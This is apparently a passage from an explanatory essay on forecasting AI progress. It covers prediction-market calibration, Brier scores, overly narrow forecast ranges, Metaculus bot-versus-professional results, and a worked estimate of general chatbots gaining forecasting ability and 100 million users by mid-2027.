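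The next step is to get the latest figures. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Carlini, a computer scientist, invited readers of his website to make 30 forecasts for 2027 and 2030. Some readers' highest estimate for the best AI in a programming contest was that it would beat fewer than half of the contestants, although Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 model could probably have done better than half of them already. He suspects that these readers had last tried AI in early 2023, when it was bad at programming. He was also surprised that readers didn't forecast prices five to ten times lower for using a model, since one good model already cost only $1 per million tokens.

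A forecaster can then extend the trend, using log-odds for a score with a maximum and percentage growth for revenue or users. If progress has recently sped up, it is better to calculate one forecast from the old rate and one from the new, and give each a probability, than to assume one rate without realizing it. For METR's time horizons at the end of 2026, the two rates give forecasts of 3.4 and 6.4 hours, and that range shows the uncertainty better than either number alone.

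### Using other people's forecasts

The median of a group's forecasts is usually a better guide than one member's forecast, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in the 2022 tournament. According to *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, this advantage depends on independent and unbiased judgments. Collecting forecasts before people discuss them helps keep them independent. If ten people have all read the same article, their forecasts may provide little more information than one person's.

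Company leaders' predictions of when AI will gain an ability within the next year or so deserve some weight if the forecaster widens them using Benjamin Todd's rule, which turns "six months" into six to 18 months. But these predictions don't indicate how many people will use the ability.

Prediction markets and forecasting sites offer ready-made group forecasts. In the largest test of them, published in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and colleagues examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subject areas over ten years. Their main finding, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), was that the forecasts were highly calibrated overall. *The knowability of the future*, the study's preprint, adds that the forecasts become calibrated early, when information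 is still scarce.

Technology was one of the exceptions. According to the Israeli news sites NEWSru.co.il and Hayadan, the platforms overestimated the chances of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chances of election events.

Grading too early probably doesn't explain the platforms' overestimate for technology, because it makes forecasts look too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) estimates the effect on Metaculus. In a set of 2,018 events, counting just 35 that had happened ahead of schedule raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. If the larger study has the same bias, the true overestimate for technology is slightly bigger than it appears.

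Forecasts about technology can be too high even though many forecasts underestimated AI. Technology is a broad category, and many questions on forecasting platforms ask whether something will happen before a deadline, so any delay can turn the answer into a "no". The Metaculus crowd underestimated AI benchmark scores between 2019 and 2023. A forecaster might lower a market's probability that a company will release a product by June, but should not apply the same correction to a forecast of a benchmark score.

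Because good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, judges markets by the Brier score instead. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are, and is 0.25 when half of them happen. A market that gives every sports team a 50% chance has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.25. A market that gives one team in each game a 100% chance and is wrong in 1% of games has a calibration error of 0.0001 and a resolution of 0.2401, so it scores 0.01.

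On this measure, Decker finds that markets are still good, though bookmakers match them on sport. He finds that markets with more money are not consistently more accurate. When Polymarket traders won bets by luck and put the winnings into other markets, the extra money did not improve accuracy in the short run. So a large sum at stake is not by itself a reason to trust a market's forecast of when an AI product will arrive.

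### How wide the range should be

Most people give ranges that are too narrow. Carlini (2025) asked respondents for ranges that had a 90% chance of containing the answer. For the programming contest, they estimated the percentage of contestants that the best AI would beat. Anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100", but Carlini found that at least half of the respondents' ranges would be wrong whatever the result.

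Carlini saw the same overconfidence across the questions. Some people were 90% sure that the most valuable AI laboratory would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, although one cautious respondent gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion. In February 2025 he thought it was too early to grade the forecasts, but said he might grade the clearest questions in 2026.

The revenue ranges in the AI Digest survey were also too narrow. Epoch AI found that only 57.7% of the 80% ranges contained the answer. If errors follow a normal distribution, an 80% range should extend 1.28 standard deviations either side of the best guess, but a range that contains the answer 57.7% of the time extends only 0.80. The respondents therefore needed revenue ranges roughly 1.6 times as wide. Measured in ratios, a range from two-thirds to one and a half times the best guess would become one from about half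 to twice. By the same calculation, Carlini's respondents needed programming ranges at least 2.4 times as wide. Both figures assume that the ranges were centred in about the right place, which was not true of the revenue forecasts, so they are better treated as a warning about narrow ranges than as exact multipliers.

### What AI forecasters add

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, run by a program that takes it through a long research process. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) says that using one is much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive. He also relays a founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such stories are weak evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

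Metaculus has run fairer tests. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
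| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap could easily be due to chance. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. But four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

The table also shows that short trends can mislead. Anyone who extended the scores in mid-2025 would have expected the bots to fall further behind. Around then, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says this was probably true at the time, but that AI is close now. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in this claim, but Wilson's results support it.

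AI forecasters are attractive mainly because they are cheap and fast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, and that prediction markets cover only a small selection of questions. An AI can forecast the release date of an obscure product today and again next week.

But success in these contests does not prove that AI can forecast AI progress. Their questions range from petrol prices to global temperatures, and Alexander says researchers still need to learn how the systems' accuracy declines on less traditional questions. One of the open problems he names is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. Forecasting a product requires this kind of judgment, because forecasters must estimate the chance of release assuming that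 the ability exists. Conditional forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody can score them if the condition is never met.

A language model has an additional weakness as a forecaster. Its training text is already months old, so it may start from outdated benchmark scores unless it searches for the latest results.

Using more bots doesn't necessarily help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten. Many bots probably run on the same few models and make the same mistakes, so averaging their forecasts removes less error than averaging the forecasts of the same number of people would.

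### The danger of always guessing sooner

Many expert forecasts have been too late, but moving an expert's date earlier does not always make it more accurate. When David Levermore cut the expected waiting times in the 2016 survey of researchers by a third, the survey's score worsened. Moving the researchers' laundry-folding forecast earlier would also have made it worse, since that date was already too early.

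Sam Altman's more recent suggestion that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 was too early for most office work, and an earlier date would have been even less accurate. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a collection of forecasts about that year, made between 2023 and 2025, and finds that most overestimated AI's abilities. The sample isn't representative, because people who expect impressive results soon are more likely to make memorable predictions. But readers are also most likely to come across these predictions.

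Some readers had already taken the difficulty of robotics and agents into account. Hardly any of Carlini's respondents expected a capable home robot by 2027, and most doubted technology companies' talk of a "year of the agent".

A correction should therefore depend on the kind of forecast and on who made it. The dates researchers gave in 2022 for when AI would be able to write and answer questions were too late, and most revenue forecasts for 2025 were too low. Company leaders' dates for agents are usually too early. Before adopting a correction, a forecaster can test it on old forecasts that it was not designed to fix. For example, shortening every predicted wait by a third works well on the 2022 survey but poorly on the 2016 one.

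### Revising the forecast

Forecasts about AI can go out of date within weeks, as METR's new record during the LEAP survey showed. Gilead and colleagues found that forecasts on the four platforms became more accurate as events approached, mainly because forecasters got better at telling which events would happen. A product forecast is therefore worth repeating every month or two, and after any major release.

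A forecast should also fall as time passes without the product appearing. Suppose a product has a 50% chance of appearing within a year, and its chance of appearing in any given month, if it hasn't already, is constant. If six months pass without it, the chance that it appears in the next six is 1 − √0.5, or about 29%. More generally, if the original chance was *P* and a fraction *f* of the time remains, the new chance is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*f*. People who leave the forecast at 50% will overestimate how many products appear by their deadlines.

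Forecasters who revise often can overreact, as the Metaculus crowd probably did when it changed its date for general AI after GPT-3. Writing down the reason for each change makes it easier for them to notice when a headline has moved their forecast more than its evidence justifies.

### A current example: chatbots that forecast

Alexander estimates that general chatbots are about six months behind specialised AI forecasters. This suggests asking whether, by 30 June 2027, the public will be able to subscribe to a general chatbot that forecasts as well as skilled people and has 100 million users. The chatbot would meet the forecasting standard if, without added forecasting software, it statistically tied with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

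De Neufville reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached this level. Adding Alexander's six months gives January 2027, five months before the deadline. But if the true lag is a year, general chatbots will just miss it. An 80% chance seems reasonable, though it would be lower if the chatbot had to beat the best individual professionals on Metaculus.

Release is unusually easy to forecast in this case because Alexander's estimate is about ChatGPT and Claude, which companies already sell to the public. The ability will probably arrive as an improvement to an existing product. If a general chatbot reaches the required level, there is perhaps a 95% chance that the public can subscribe to it by the deadline. The main risk is that the first model to qualify is one its owner has not yet released.

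A forecast of how many people will use the ability depends on whether having access counts as use. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. If OpenAI includes the ability in its standard paid plan, 100 million people will have it at once, even if they never ask for a forecast. The chance of this is about 70%, allowing for the possibility that a rival gets there first or that OpenAI limits the ability to a more expensive plan.

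A stricter standard is 100 million people asking for a forecast every week. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, so about one in nine would have to ask for one. That total doesn't show what people use ChatGPT for, so this is the least certain input, and a 10% chance of meeting the standard is little more than a guess.

| Step | 100 million have access | 100 million use it weekly |
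|---|---|---|
| Ability | 80% | 80% |
| Release, given the ability | 95% | 95% |
| Users, given release | 70% | 10% |
| All three | 53% | 8% |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of seven, even though they use the same assumptions about the technology. A better estimate of how often people ask chatbots about the future would improve the second forecast more than any further research on AI's abilities would.

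The first number, 80%, will need revising soonest. If no general chatbot has reached the required level by the end of March 2027, the formula for elapsed time lowers it to about 50%. News that the best chatbots were still well behind would justify a larger cut.
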